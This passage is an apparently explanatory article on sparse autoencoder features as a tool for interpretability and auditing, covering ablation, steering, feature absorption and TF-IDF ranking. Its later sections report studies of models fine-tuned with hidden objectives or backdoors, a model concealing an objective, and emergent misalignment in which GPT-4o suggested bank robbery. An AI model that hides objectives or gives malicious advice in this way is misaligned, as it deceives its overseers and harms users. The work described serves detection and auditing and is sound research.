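# Using sparse autoencoder features to find what drives a language model's behaviour, and how the method misleads

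## How SAE features are used to explain what a model did

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a language model as a sum of a few active components, chosen from many thousands or millions. Each component is called a *feature* or, in some papers, a "latent". Ideally, a feature tracks one recognisable thing, such as Arabic script, the Golden Gate Bridge, or a bug in a piece of code. Researchers use features, among other things, to explain single outputs, such as why a model refused a request or why it named one city rather than another. The explanation is usually a short list of labelled features.

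*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early paper on the method, presented it as a way to pinpoint "the features responsible for a given behaviour". Calling a feature responsible is a causal claim. Guo, Li and Chen point out in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) that researchers mostly find their features by observing which activations correlate with a behaviour, and only afterwards use them to intervene in the model. Features found this way may not cause the behaviour they correlate with.

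### The residual stream

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives, at each position, a probability for every possible next token. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts. The attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position by itself. Both parts read the vector and add their output to it:

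$$x \leftarrow x + \text{attention}(x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \text{MLP}(x)$$

Because each layer only adds to the vector, the vector at any depth is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. This running sum is called the residual stream, a description that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). After the last layer, an output matrix converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the model turns the logits into probabilities.

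A model's activations at one layer and one position form a vector of numbers. Interpreting these numbers one at a time works badly, as does interpreting individual MLP neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a one-layer transformer that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They favour superposition as the explanation, meaning that the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, or combination of neurons. This can work because any one piece of text involves only a few of the features. An SAE is an attempt to recover the separate features from the activations.

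### The sparse autoencoder

Let $x$ be the activation vector at one layer and one token. The SAE has an encoder, which computes the features, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The vector $f$ is much longer than $x$, and its entry $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ on this token. Column $i$ of $W_{dec}$, written $d_i$ below, is that feature's direction. The decoder starts with the constant $b_{dec}$ and adds $f_i$ times $d_i$ for each active feature.

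To train the SAE, researchers freeze the language model, run a large corpus through it, collect the activations, and adjust the SAE's weights to minimise a loss. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert\,\Big]$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises total activation, which pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero on any given token. Without the factor $\lVert d_i\rVert$, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$, with no change to the reconstruction. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. Shu, Wu and colleagues explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) that raising $\lambda$ reduces the number of active features, which makes them easier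 to read but loses information. Later designs often enforce sparsity in the encoder. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest activations, and a JumpReLU SAE sets every activation below a threshold to zero.

The reconstruction is never exact. What the SAE misses is the error term $\epsilon(x)$:

$$x = \hat{x} + \epsilon(x)$$

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. Up to 35% of the variance could therefore remain in the error term, which has no features or labels but is still used by the model. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) studied two small open models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, in *Sparse Feature Circuits* and found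 that deleting the residual stream's error terms severely disrupted the model's performance.

The loss depends on how accurately and sparsely the features reconstruct $x$, not on whether later layers use them. Bricken and colleagues noted that an SAE could therefore, in theory, learn features that reflect only structure in the training text and have no relevance to how the network works. They tested the effect of features on the output separately.

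### From a behaviour to an explanation

The procedure follows a fairly standard order, which an example from Templeton and colleagues illustrates. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet the unfinished sentence "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which the model completes with "Sacramento".

1. The investigator chooses a behaviour and expresses it as a number, $m$. Here $m$ was the logit of "Sacramento" minus the logit of "Albany", the model's most likely wrong capital. Marks and colleagues, studying grammatical agreement, took the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is".
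2. She chooses the prompts, the layer and the token positions. One prompt may do, or she may want pairs that differ in a single respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer because they expected abstract features there. For some other prompts, that layer mostly gave them features of the input words or of the coming output. They suspected that the interesting computation lay earlier or later.
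3. She runs the model, records $x$ at those positions and passes it through the encoder. With a few hundred active features per token, even a short sentence yields thousands of activations.
4. She ranks the features, because nobody can read them all. One family of scores goes by activity: a TF-IDF score, for instance, favours features that are strong on the chosen tokens and rare elsewhere. The other goes by attribution, a gradient-based estimate of how much $m$ would change if the feature were gone.
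5. She labels the features at the top, usually with automatic descriptions, which another language model writes after reading the texts on which a feature is most active.
6. She states a hypothesis about how the labelled features led to the output.
7. She tests it by intervening: she changes the features and measures what happens to $m$.

In the Kobe Bryant case, the five features whose removal had the largest effect were labelled Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and Los Angeles Lakers. These labels suggest that the model may have gone from the player to his team, then to the city, the state and the state's capital. This chain would have been hard to find by ranking features by activity. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt, the California feature the 97th and the Los Angeles feature the 162nd. Only three of the ten most active features were among the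 ten whose removal had the largest effect.

Templeton and colleagues then changed the prompt to ask for the biggest rival of Kobe Bryant's team (the answer is Boston). Removing the Kobe Bryant or the Lakers feature still had a large effect, but removing the California or Los Angeles features hardly mattered. This is a good check, because a feature that was only associated with basketball in Los Angeles should have behaved alike on both prompts. The researchers also call the example somewhat cherry-picked. The choice of $m$ in the first step partly affected which features looked important. With a different baseline token in place of "Albany", features for trivia questions or for geographical locations in general could come up instead.

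The same steps can also be used to fix a model. Marks and colleagues studied a classifier that had learned to rely on gender when predicting a person's profession from a text. A human judge read the labels of the influential features and marked those irrelevant to the task. Removing those features helped the classifier generalise better.

### Ablation and steering

Two interventions do most of the testing. *Ablation* takes a feature away. In zero-ablation the investigator sets $f_i$ to zero, and in mean-ablation she sets it to its average $\bar{f}_i$ over some set of texts. In terms of the activation vector,

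$$x' = x - f_i\,d_i \qquad \text{or} \qquad x' = x - (f_i - \bar{f}_i)\,d_i$$

and the rest of the model runs on $x'$. The error term stays in place, so the feature's own contribution is the only thing that changes at that point. The effect is the difference in $m$, which Marks and colleagues write in the notation of causal inference:

$$\text{effect} = m\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(f_i = 0)\big) - m(x)$$

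The "do" marks a value set by hand rather than observed. If the feature was helping to produce the behaviour, the effect is negative.

*Steering* pushes the other way, by adding some multiple of the feature's direction:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,d_i$$

Templeton and colleagues used a variant called clamping, which holds a feature at a fixed value at every token position. They expressed these values as multiples of the highest activation they had seen on the SAE's training data, and typically tried multiples between −10 and 10. They usually had to go beyond the feature's natural range to get interesting results. At extremes such as 100 times the maximum, the model broke down and, for example, repeated one token endlessly.

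Ablation and steering are biased in different ways. Several features often produce the same behaviour, so the others can sustain it when one is ablated, and ablation then understates that feature's role. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind assistant personas, gives this as its reason for preferring steering, which still works when features are redundant. The paper also acknowledges that steering puts the model into states it would not reach by itself, and that the usual strength is a conventional heuristic chosen to keep the text readable. The two methods can also give completely different results for the same feature: if $f_i$ is already zero on a prompt, zero-ablating it changes nothing, while steering with it may change the output greatly.

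### Three claims in one sentence

A sentence like "the code-error feature explains this answer" can mean that the feature was active, that changing it could change the output, or that it caused this output. Each claim needs different evidence, and the procedure above makes it easy to collect evidence for one claim and report a different one.

Reading off $f_i$ shows whether a feature was active. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, on division by zero and on invalid function inputs, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English. They concluded that it represents errors in code, but noted that these observations support only the claim that the feature responds to bugs, and that they did not yet have evidence that it affects the model's behaviour. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026)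 states the general rule that a causal claim requires intervening on the feature and measuring the change that follows.

Steering can show that changing a feature could change the output. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the code-error feature to three times its maximum, the model responded to correct code with an invented error message. When they gave it faulty code and clamped the feature to minus five times the maximum, it gave the result the code would have produced without the bug. Later layers clearly respond to this feature's direction. But steering works just as well where the feature was inactive. With the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge, which does not explain why it gives its usual answer when someone asks what it is. Templeton and colleagues also produced racist text by clamping a feature for hatred and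 slurs to 20 times its maximum, and warned that the model would not necessarily say such things in normal operation.

To show that a feature caused a particular output, an investigator has to start from the feature's actual activation on that prompt and test what would have happened if it had been different. Ablation does this, and its result is always relative to a measure and a baseline. For example, the California feature contributed to "Sacramento" as against "Albany", compared with a run in which its activation was zero. A clear effect from zero-ablation implies that the feature was active and that changing it could change the output. Neither condition alone guarantees such an effect, because an active feature may not affect the output, and a feature that could change the output may have been inactive on that prompt. A null result doesn't entirely rule out a feature either, because other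 features can often produce the same effect when it is removed.

Bricken and colleagues gathered all the relevant kinds of evidence for one feature, labelled as Arabic script, in their one-layer model. Text in Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. Ablating the feature on Arabic text made the Arabic tokens less likely, and the only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks shared with other scripts. Finally, they gave the model a row of plain numerals, where the feature would not normally be active, held the feature at its highest observed value, and sampled from the model to check that the output shifted towards Arabic script. These checks took a lot of work for one feature, and Arabic script is unusually easy to check for because a computer can recognise it from the characters alone.

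### An invented example

The numbers below are invented. Suppose that a model has produced some behaviour, and that an investigator examines a single token of a single prompt, where the SAE gives these values for five features:

| Feature | Activation | Density | Gradient of the behaviour's log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| B | 12 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| C | 3 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
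| D | 9 | 0.00001 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0.002 | 2.0 |

The activation is $f_i$ on that token. The density is the share of tokens in a large reference corpus on which the feature is active. In ordinary text, A is active on half of tokens and D on one in a hundred thousand. The gradient is the rate at which the log-probability of the behaviour rises as we add a very small amount of the feature's direction to $x$. E has a gradient even though its activation is zero, because we can add any direction to $x$ whether or not the feature was active.

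## Errors already present in the features before they are ranked

The table of features A to E compares only the features the SAE produced. If the SAE has split a cause across many features, merged it into a feature with a different label, or left it in the error term, sorting the rows differently won't recover it.

### One concept spread over several features

*Feature splitting* happens when one concept has several features. Bricken and colleagues saw a feature for base64 text, a way of writing binary data in letters and digits, split into three more specific features in a larger SAE. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features in Gemma-2-2B that detect a word's first letter, and found two for L, one for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and one for tokens starting with a capital. They do not regard this as a fault in itself, since anyone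 who looks at the two features can recognise them.

Splitting a concept across several features becomes a problem when an investigator scores features one at a time. Suppose a concept raises the log-probability of a behaviour by 1.0, and the SAE divides this effect equally over ten features, all active on the same token, so that each scores 0.1. An unrelated feature that scores 0.2, perhaps because it makes the same next word slightly more likely for grammatical reasons, now ranks above all ten, although the concept had five times its effect. With ten such unrelated features, the concept would not appear in the top ten.

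The two L features would cause a different problem, because their scores shrink when the investigator averages over many prompts. A token starts with either a small or a capital letter, so only one of the two features is active on any token, and it receives the full score there. If ten features each have an effect of 1.0 on a tenth of the prompts, each averages only 0.1.

The obvious remedy is to score features as a group, since ablating all ten together gives the full 1.0 if their effects add up. But larger groups tend to score higher because they contain more features. Ten unrelated features at 0.2 each add up to 2.0, so a group's score means little until the investigator compares it with random groups of the same size. She also has to know which features belong together. Chanin and colleagues trained a classifier to detect the concept from the best *k* features, and counted an additional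 feature as part of the split if it raised the classifier's F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) by more than 0.03. This method needs labelled examples, so it works only for concepts the investigator already suspects.

Groups of features also carry over better from one SAE to another than single features do. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compares SAEs trained with different random seeds. The paper takes attribution graphs, which record how strongly features influence one another and the output, and translates each from one SAE's features into another's. When a single feature replaced each original one, the translated graph reproduced only 0.246 of the original, measured by squared size. With up to 32 features for each original one, the share rose to 0.568. An explanation in terms of single features therefore depends a good deal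 on the training run, and even large groups do not remove this dependence.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

The researcher chooses the number of features in an SAE, called its dictionary size, before training. Bricken and colleagues had conjectured that a large enough dictionary might contain the model's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), using eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features on GPT-2 Small. They repeated part of the work on Gemma-2-2B.

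Their first method, called stitching, moves features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a feature improves the reconstruction, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If adding it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and now counts it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted features by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In GPT-2, features with a similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller SAE tended to carry new information.

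The SAE with 1,536 features had 657 with no close match in the SAE with 768. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure", and the most similar features in the smaller SAE had a similarity of about 0.3. On inputs where this feature was active, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose from 2.23 to 2.52. If a model's behaviour depended on "make sure", an investigator using the smaller SAE would have no feature for that phrase to rank.

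Larger SAEs also have the opposite problem: they can combine separate concepts into one feature. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger SAE can use nine features, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine because fewer are active at once. If the model's answer depended only on colour, the apparent cause in the larger SAE would be "blue square" on one prompt and "blue circle" on another, and both labels would wrongly suggest that shape played a part.

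To test whether real features are combinations of this kind, the researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE approximated each direction using about four of its 2,304 components. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into components for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The components are therefore informative, although they explain only 55% of the variance in the feature directions.

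Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and they advise trying several sizes on the task at hand. Their methods do not determine which size to use. When they used the single best feature as a classifier on eight datasets, how accuracy changed with size differed between datasets. They did not test dictionaries with millions of features, like those of Templeton and colleagues.

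### Features with arbitrary exceptions

Chanin and colleagues describe a less visible fault, *feature absorption*. It arises when one concept always comes with another: every occurrence of the word "short" is also an occurrence of a word starting with S. Let $u$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $v$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. On the token "short", the activation contains $u + v$. An SAE can rebuild it in two ways:

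- Two features, with directions $u$ and $v$, are both active at strength 1. Under the loss given earlier, the sparsity penalty is $\lambda(1 + 1) = 2\lambda$.
- One feature with direction $u + v$ is active at strength 1, and the "starts with S" feature is off. The penalty is $\lambda\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41\lambda$.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can represent the word "short" with two active features, "starts with S" and "short", or with a single "short" feature that absorbs the "starts with S" information. Both solutions rebuild the activation perfectly, but training favours the second because it uses fewer active features. The "starts with S" feature then works normally on other words but is silent on "short". Tests on artificial data with four known features confirmed this. When the four occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one occurred only together with another, the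 SAE learned the absorbed solution.

They then found the same thing in Gemma-2-2B. In one layer 3 SAE, feature 6510 detects tokens starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but it does not activate on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of that word, activates instead. The researchers asked the model for the first letter of "short" and measured the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the others. Ablating feature 1085 changed this difference far more than ablating any other feature. Feature 1085's direction aligns with "starts with S" only about a fifth as well as feature 6510's does, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the concept. When they removed the "starts with S" component from feature 1085 before ablating it, the effect disappeared.

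An investigator who ablated the silent feature 6510 would see no change, and might conclude that the model did not use a representation of the first letter. She could also be misled if she ranked features by their effect. Feature 1085 would be at the top, and its label, about the word "short", is accurate but leaves out the part of the feature that produced the answer. Grouping features by label would not help, because feature 1085 would not be in the group for the letter S. To find the hidden component, she needs the concept's direction from another source, such as a classifier trained on labelled activations, which means she must already suspect the concept.

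Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low, because it includes a case only if the main features are completely inactive and a single other feature has a much larger effect than the rest. They also measured absorption only for first letters, which are easy to check, so we don't know the rate for concepts such as deception, where unnoticed exceptions in a feature would matter more.

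### Features that miss similar texts

Absorption is one reason a feature may be inactive on text that fits its label. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often this happens, whatever the cause. For each feature, they collected 15 short texts on which it was active, had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar texts, and defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of new texts on which it was active. GPT-4.1-mini saw the example texts but no description of the feature, so a bad description could not lower the score.

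One study sampled 10,000 features from an SAE with about a million features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. It excluded features that were too rare or that often stopped activating when the example was shortened, which left 2,061. Most had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 whose automatic descriptions scored at least 0.9 out of 1, 82 (6%) were active on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 of those on a fifth or fewer. A feature with a high description score can therefore still miss many texts that contain its concept.

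The new texts might have been bad imitations, so human judges compared them with the originals without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the 62 new texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the examples, close to the 83% for texts that had activated it. Only one of the 62 seemed unrelated.

Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. At each size, SAEs with more active features per token scored higher. These averages probably overstate the SAEs' sensitivity, because the filters removed 51% of the features at the smaller size and 79% at the larger, and tended to keep common features that don't depend on long contexts.

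In September 2026, Huang, Jiang and colleagues reported a partly opposite result for TopK SAEs in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They tested whether a feature active on a text stays active on a paraphrase of it. They trained SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 with every combination of three dictionary sizes and three values of *k* (the number of features kept), using three random seeds for each combination. The table gives the average sensitivity of rare features, those active on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs.

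| Setting | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 32, 64, 128 | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Dictionary size = 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Increasing *k*, the number of features allowed to be active, made the rare features less reliable, while dictionary size had little effect. Over the same range of *k*, reconstruction error fell from 1.35 to 0.89 at the largest dictionary size, so someone who chose the SAE with the lowest reconstruction error would have picked the least sensitive one.

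Huang and colleagues trace the loss to the cutoff between the last feature the SAE keeps and the first it drops. With a higher *k*, the scores around the cutoff lie closer together, and a small change in wording can reorder them. For a sentence about the band BIGBANG, one feature ranked 128th, the last place kept, with a score only 0.022 above the cutoff. After a paraphrase, it fell to 155th. Paraphrasing removed 94% of the active features nearest the cutoff and 0.6% of those farthest from it. A public JumpReLU SAE for Gemma-2-9B showed the same pattern, with 62% of features dropping out when they were near their threshold and 1.5% when they were far above it.

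The two studies measured different things, which may explain why they disagree about the number of active features. Tian and colleagues looked at individual tokens and accepted features active as few as 15 times in two million tokens, far less often than the features Huang and colleagues call rare. Huang and colleagues averaged the activations over each text before applying the SAE, although SAEs normally work on single tokens, so their figures are weak evidence of what happens on one token of one prompt. The cutoff mechanism is more convincing, because it predicts which features drop out and appears in a different kind of SAE.

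To check a single explanation, an investigator should therefore paraphrase the prompt and see whether the same features return. If the features change but the behaviour doesn't, the first list depended partly on the prompt's wording. Huang and colleagues also tried to fix this problem during training, by penalising the SAE when a feature active on a text fell below its competitors on the paraphrase. On texts they had not used to design the method, the sensitivity of rare features in GPT-2 rose from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. The penalty did not help on Gemma-2-9B.

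### Causes left in the reconstruction error

The features miss some of what the model uses. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) proposes two tests for this. The task uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". Here $m$ is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name.

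The first test replaces the activation $x$ with the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and checks whether the model still prefers the right name. The second replaces $x$ with its average over many prompts plus the error term $\epsilon(x)$, which removes what the features contributed on this prompt and keeps what the SAE missed. If the error term contains nothing useful for the task, the model should do as badly as it does with the average alone. The second test is needed because the error term may also carry the answer, even when the reconstruction is sufficient for the task.

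An investigator can include the error term in her ranking by treating it as one more feature. Since $x - \epsilon(x) = \hat{x}$, its ablation effect is

$$m(\hat{x}) - m(x)$$

and costs one additional run of the model. Suppose that the labelled features at the top of her list have effects of −0.3 and −0.2, and the error term has an effect of −0.6. She then knows that her labels may leave out the largest contribution, but not what that contribution is.

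A large effect from removing $\epsilon(x)$ need not come from a missing concept, either. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) hypothesizes that the error has two main sources. The part that a linear function of $x$ can predict would be mostly features the SAE has not yet learned and dense components, which a sparse code represents badly. The rest would be mostly error that the SAE itself introduces. Removing $\epsilon(x)$ puts that introduced error into the activation, and the model's output may change for that reason alone.

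Better training can shrink the error. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, changed the loss for the last 25 million training tokens, a few percent of the usual total, so that it also penalised changes in the model's output probabilities. Inserting a reconstruction normally makes the model worse at predicting text, and this change reduced the damage by 20 to 50%. Larger dictionaries also shrink the error, but slowly. In the GPT-2 SAEs of Leask and colleagues, 128 times as many features reduced the reconstruction error from 2.72 to 1.14. Larger dictionaries also bring the absorption that Chanin and colleagues found in wider SAEs, and the lower sensitivity that Tian and colleagues found.

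### Using one model's SAE on another

Training an SAE and labelling its features is expensive, so an investigator may want to apply an existing SAE to a fine-tuned version of the model it came from. The encoder will accept the new activations and return features with their old labels. But suppose that fine-tuning has added a new component to the activation on some token, so that

$$x' = x + c\,v$$

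where $v$ is a direction the original model did not use and $c$ is its strength. Before the ReLU, the score of feature $i$ changes by $c\,(w_i \cdot v)$, where $w_i$ is that feature's row of the encoder. If $v$ is perpendicular to every row, no feature changes and the whole new component goes into the error term. If $c$ is 5 and $w_i \cdot v$ is 0.2, an active feature rises by 1 and the investigator reads the new behaviour under an old label. In both cases the SAE has no feature for what fine-tuning added, which is often just what she is looking for.

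Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, measured a related mismatch between separately developed models. They trained one shared dictionary on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and used its features to reconstruct the activations of a fifth, fitting only a new linear decoder. The dictionary left 31 to 53% of the variance unexplained in the models it was trained on, 59% in a held-out Mistral model and 73% in a held-out Qwen model. These figures are not estimates for fine-tuning, since a model and its fine-tuned version usually have much more in common than Mistral and Llama do.

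In a second experiment, closer to the case of fine-tuning, Wu and Che used small fine-tuning updates to give the two held-out models hidden objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. They then trained a second SAE only on what the shared dictionary had failed to reconstruct. In all six runs (three per model), the top-ranked feature of this second SAE corresponded to the planted objective. The information was therefore in the part an investigator would miss by reading only the shared features. Recovering it required training the second SAE and labelling its features from scratch.

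Before relying on an SAE trained on the original model, an investigator can run the original and fine-tuned models on the same texts and compare the SAE's reconstruction errors. Clearly higher errors on the fine-tuned model suggest that the SAE may fit it poorly. A small average increase does not prove a good fit, because a new behaviour may affect only a few tokens, so the investigator should also compare errors on the tokens where the behaviour occurs.

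## Ranking features by how active they are: TF-IDF and activation differences

Even when an SAE has good features for a behaviour, the investigator has to find them. Ranking features by how active they are takes the least compute, since it needs only one run of the model and no gradients. But this ranking tends to favour features that are active almost everywhere, so researchers correct for how common each feature is or compare its activation across models or texts.

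### From words to features

Search engines have a similar problem with words. "The" occurs many times in almost every document, so counting it does not help to find the right one. *A Fisher's exact test justification of the TF-IDF term-weighting scheme* (2025) traces the standard solution to Spärck Jones, who proposed what is now called inverse document frequency (IDF) in 1972. A year later, Salton and Yang multiplied it by the term frequency (TF), the number of times a word occurs in the document:

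$$\text{TF-IDF}(i,j) = n_{ij}\,\log\frac{d}{b_i}$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of times word $i$ occurs in document $j$, $d$ is the number of documents in the collection, and $b_i$ is the number of documents that contain word $i$. If every document contains "the", its score is zero, because $\log 1 = 0$. A word that occurs five times in document $j$ and appears in one document in a thousand scores $5 \times 6.9 = 34.5$ with natural logarithms.

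Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, adapted the idea to SAE features while searching for secrets that they had trained models to keep:

$$\text{score}(f) = \Big(\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} a_f(i)\Big)\cdot \log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

Here $S$ is the set of tokens the investigator has chosen, $a_f(i)$ is the feature's activation on token $i$, and $d_f$ is its density. Mean activation replaces the word count in TF-IDF, and density replaces the share of documents. This was meant to avoid features that are active so often that they are probably uninformative.

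TF-IDF on features is easy to confuse with TF-IDF on words, which needs only the text, not the model. The word version is a useful baseline because if the unusual words in a transcript already suggest the same explanation as the features, the SAE has added little.

Rarity weighting was invented for search and works well there, including when SAE features take the place of words. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) ranked the features of a passage about the cost of living in the 1960s. Without IDF, general features such as "Definitions and concept distinctions in text" dominated the ranking. With IDF, a feature for financial and social benchmarks around 1960 came first. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) tested features on matching tasks, such as pairing mathematical statements written in different formal languages. Without the rarity weight, the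 features did worse than the model's ordinary activations in 15 of 18 comparisons and barely better in the other three. However, search only requires telling texts apart, and a feature can be excellent for that while having no effect on what the model writes next.

### The scores in the invented example

The table below applies the formula to features A to E from the earlier example, using natural logarithms. $S$ contains only the one token. The last column multiplies activation by gradient to estimate how far the behaviour's log-probability would fall without the feature. This estimate assumes that the gradient stays constant as the activation falls to zero.

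| Feature | Activation | log(1/density) | TF-IDF score | Fall in log-probability if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 9 | 11.51 | 103.6 | 0 |
| B | 12 | 4.61 | 55.3 | 0.24 |
| A | 40 | 0.69 | 27.7 | 0.20 |
| C | 3 | 6.91 | 20.7 | 1.50 |
| E | 0 | 6.21 | 0 | 0 |

D comes first although removing it would change nothing. C has more than six times the effect of any other feature and comes fourth.

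D ranks first because it is rare. Every tenfold fall in density adds about 2.3 to the logarithm, whatever the feature does. A large SAE can also have so many rare features that several are active on any given token. If a million features each activate at random on one token in 100,000, about ten will be active on each token, and they could fill a top-ten list. The densities of such features are also hard to estimate. In a reference corpus of 100,000 tokens, a feature like D would activate once on average, and there is a 37% chance that it would not activate at all. Its estimated density would then be zero and its score infinite, unless the investigator sets a minimum density.

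TF-IDF can also rank common features too low. A would need an activation of about 150 to match D's score, and a feature that is active on every token scores zero however strongly it activates. A search engine can reasonably ignore "the", but a feature that is active throughout the assistant's replies can be what keeps their tone polite.

How common a feature is depends on the reference corpus. Suppose D is active on 30% of tokens in chat transcripts but almost never in ordinary web text. Measured against chat transcripts, D scores 10.8 and ranks below C. Each score correctly describes how unusual the feature is relative to its corpus, but the choice of corpus can decide which features the investigator examines first.

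The choice of tokens matters as much. Suppose she averages activations over a 50-token answer instead of using the single token. B, C and D are active only on that token, while A has an activation of 40 on half of the tokens. A now scores 13.9, D 2.1, B 1.1 and C 0.4. A, the most common feature, has moved from third place to first, and C still ranks below it.

An informal experiment compared responses in which a model trained to hide an objective either concealed or confessed it. When activations were averaged over the response alone, 43 features were significantly more active during concealment, but the difference disappeared when the average covered the whole conversation. Both responses in a pair follow the same prompt, so including the prompt adds the same tokens to both averages and dilutes the difference. If the response makes up a tenth of the conversation, the difference shrinks to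 about a tenth of its size. The experiment included no steering or ablation, so it doesn't establish whether any of the 43 features contributed to the concealment.

Activation scales differ between features too. A feature with a shorter direction must have a larger activation to contribute the same amount, so it scores higher. Multiplying each activation by $\lVert d_i\rVert$, as the sparsity penalty does, corrects for this. Even then, a value of 40 may be ordinary for one feature and the highest ever recorded for another, so it also helps to compare each activation with that feature's usual range.

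None of these corrections uses the gradient column. D would still score 103.6 if its gradient were 5 or −5 instead of 0, so a feature that works against the behaviour can rank as high as one that promotes it. Other scores based on activity have the same limit. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool that ranks features by how strongly their activity is associated with a classifier's predictions, and warns that the rankings show correlation, not causal impact.

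### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

When the behaviour appeared after fine-tuning, the investigator has a more natural comparison than a reference corpus. She can run both models on the same texts and subtract:

$$\Delta_i = \bar{f}_i^{\;\text{fine-tuned}} - \bar{f}_i^{\;\text{original}}$$

Ranking by activation difference gives a score of zero to any feature that is equally active in both models, so it needs no correction for density, and a common feature can still rank highly if fine-tuning made it stronger. Features still differ in scale, so one that rises from 40 to 44 ranks above one that rises from 0 to 3. The two models should also be compared on identical texts. If each model writes its own answers, the feature activations will differ partly because the words do. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), which looks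 for features behind backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger phrase sets off), avoids this problem by giving the clean model and the backdoored one the same triggered prompts.

The main success of this approach comes from Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Emergent misalignment means that a model trained on bad examples in a narrow area starts to behave maliciously in unrelated ones. After training on incorrect car-maintenance advice, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4o responded to a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. The researchers wanted to know what had changed inside the model, and proceeded in three steps:

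1. They ran an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o and on nine versions of it fine-tuned on obviously incorrect answers, using 44 prompts that tend to reveal misalignment. They ordered the features by average increase in activation and kept the top 1,000.
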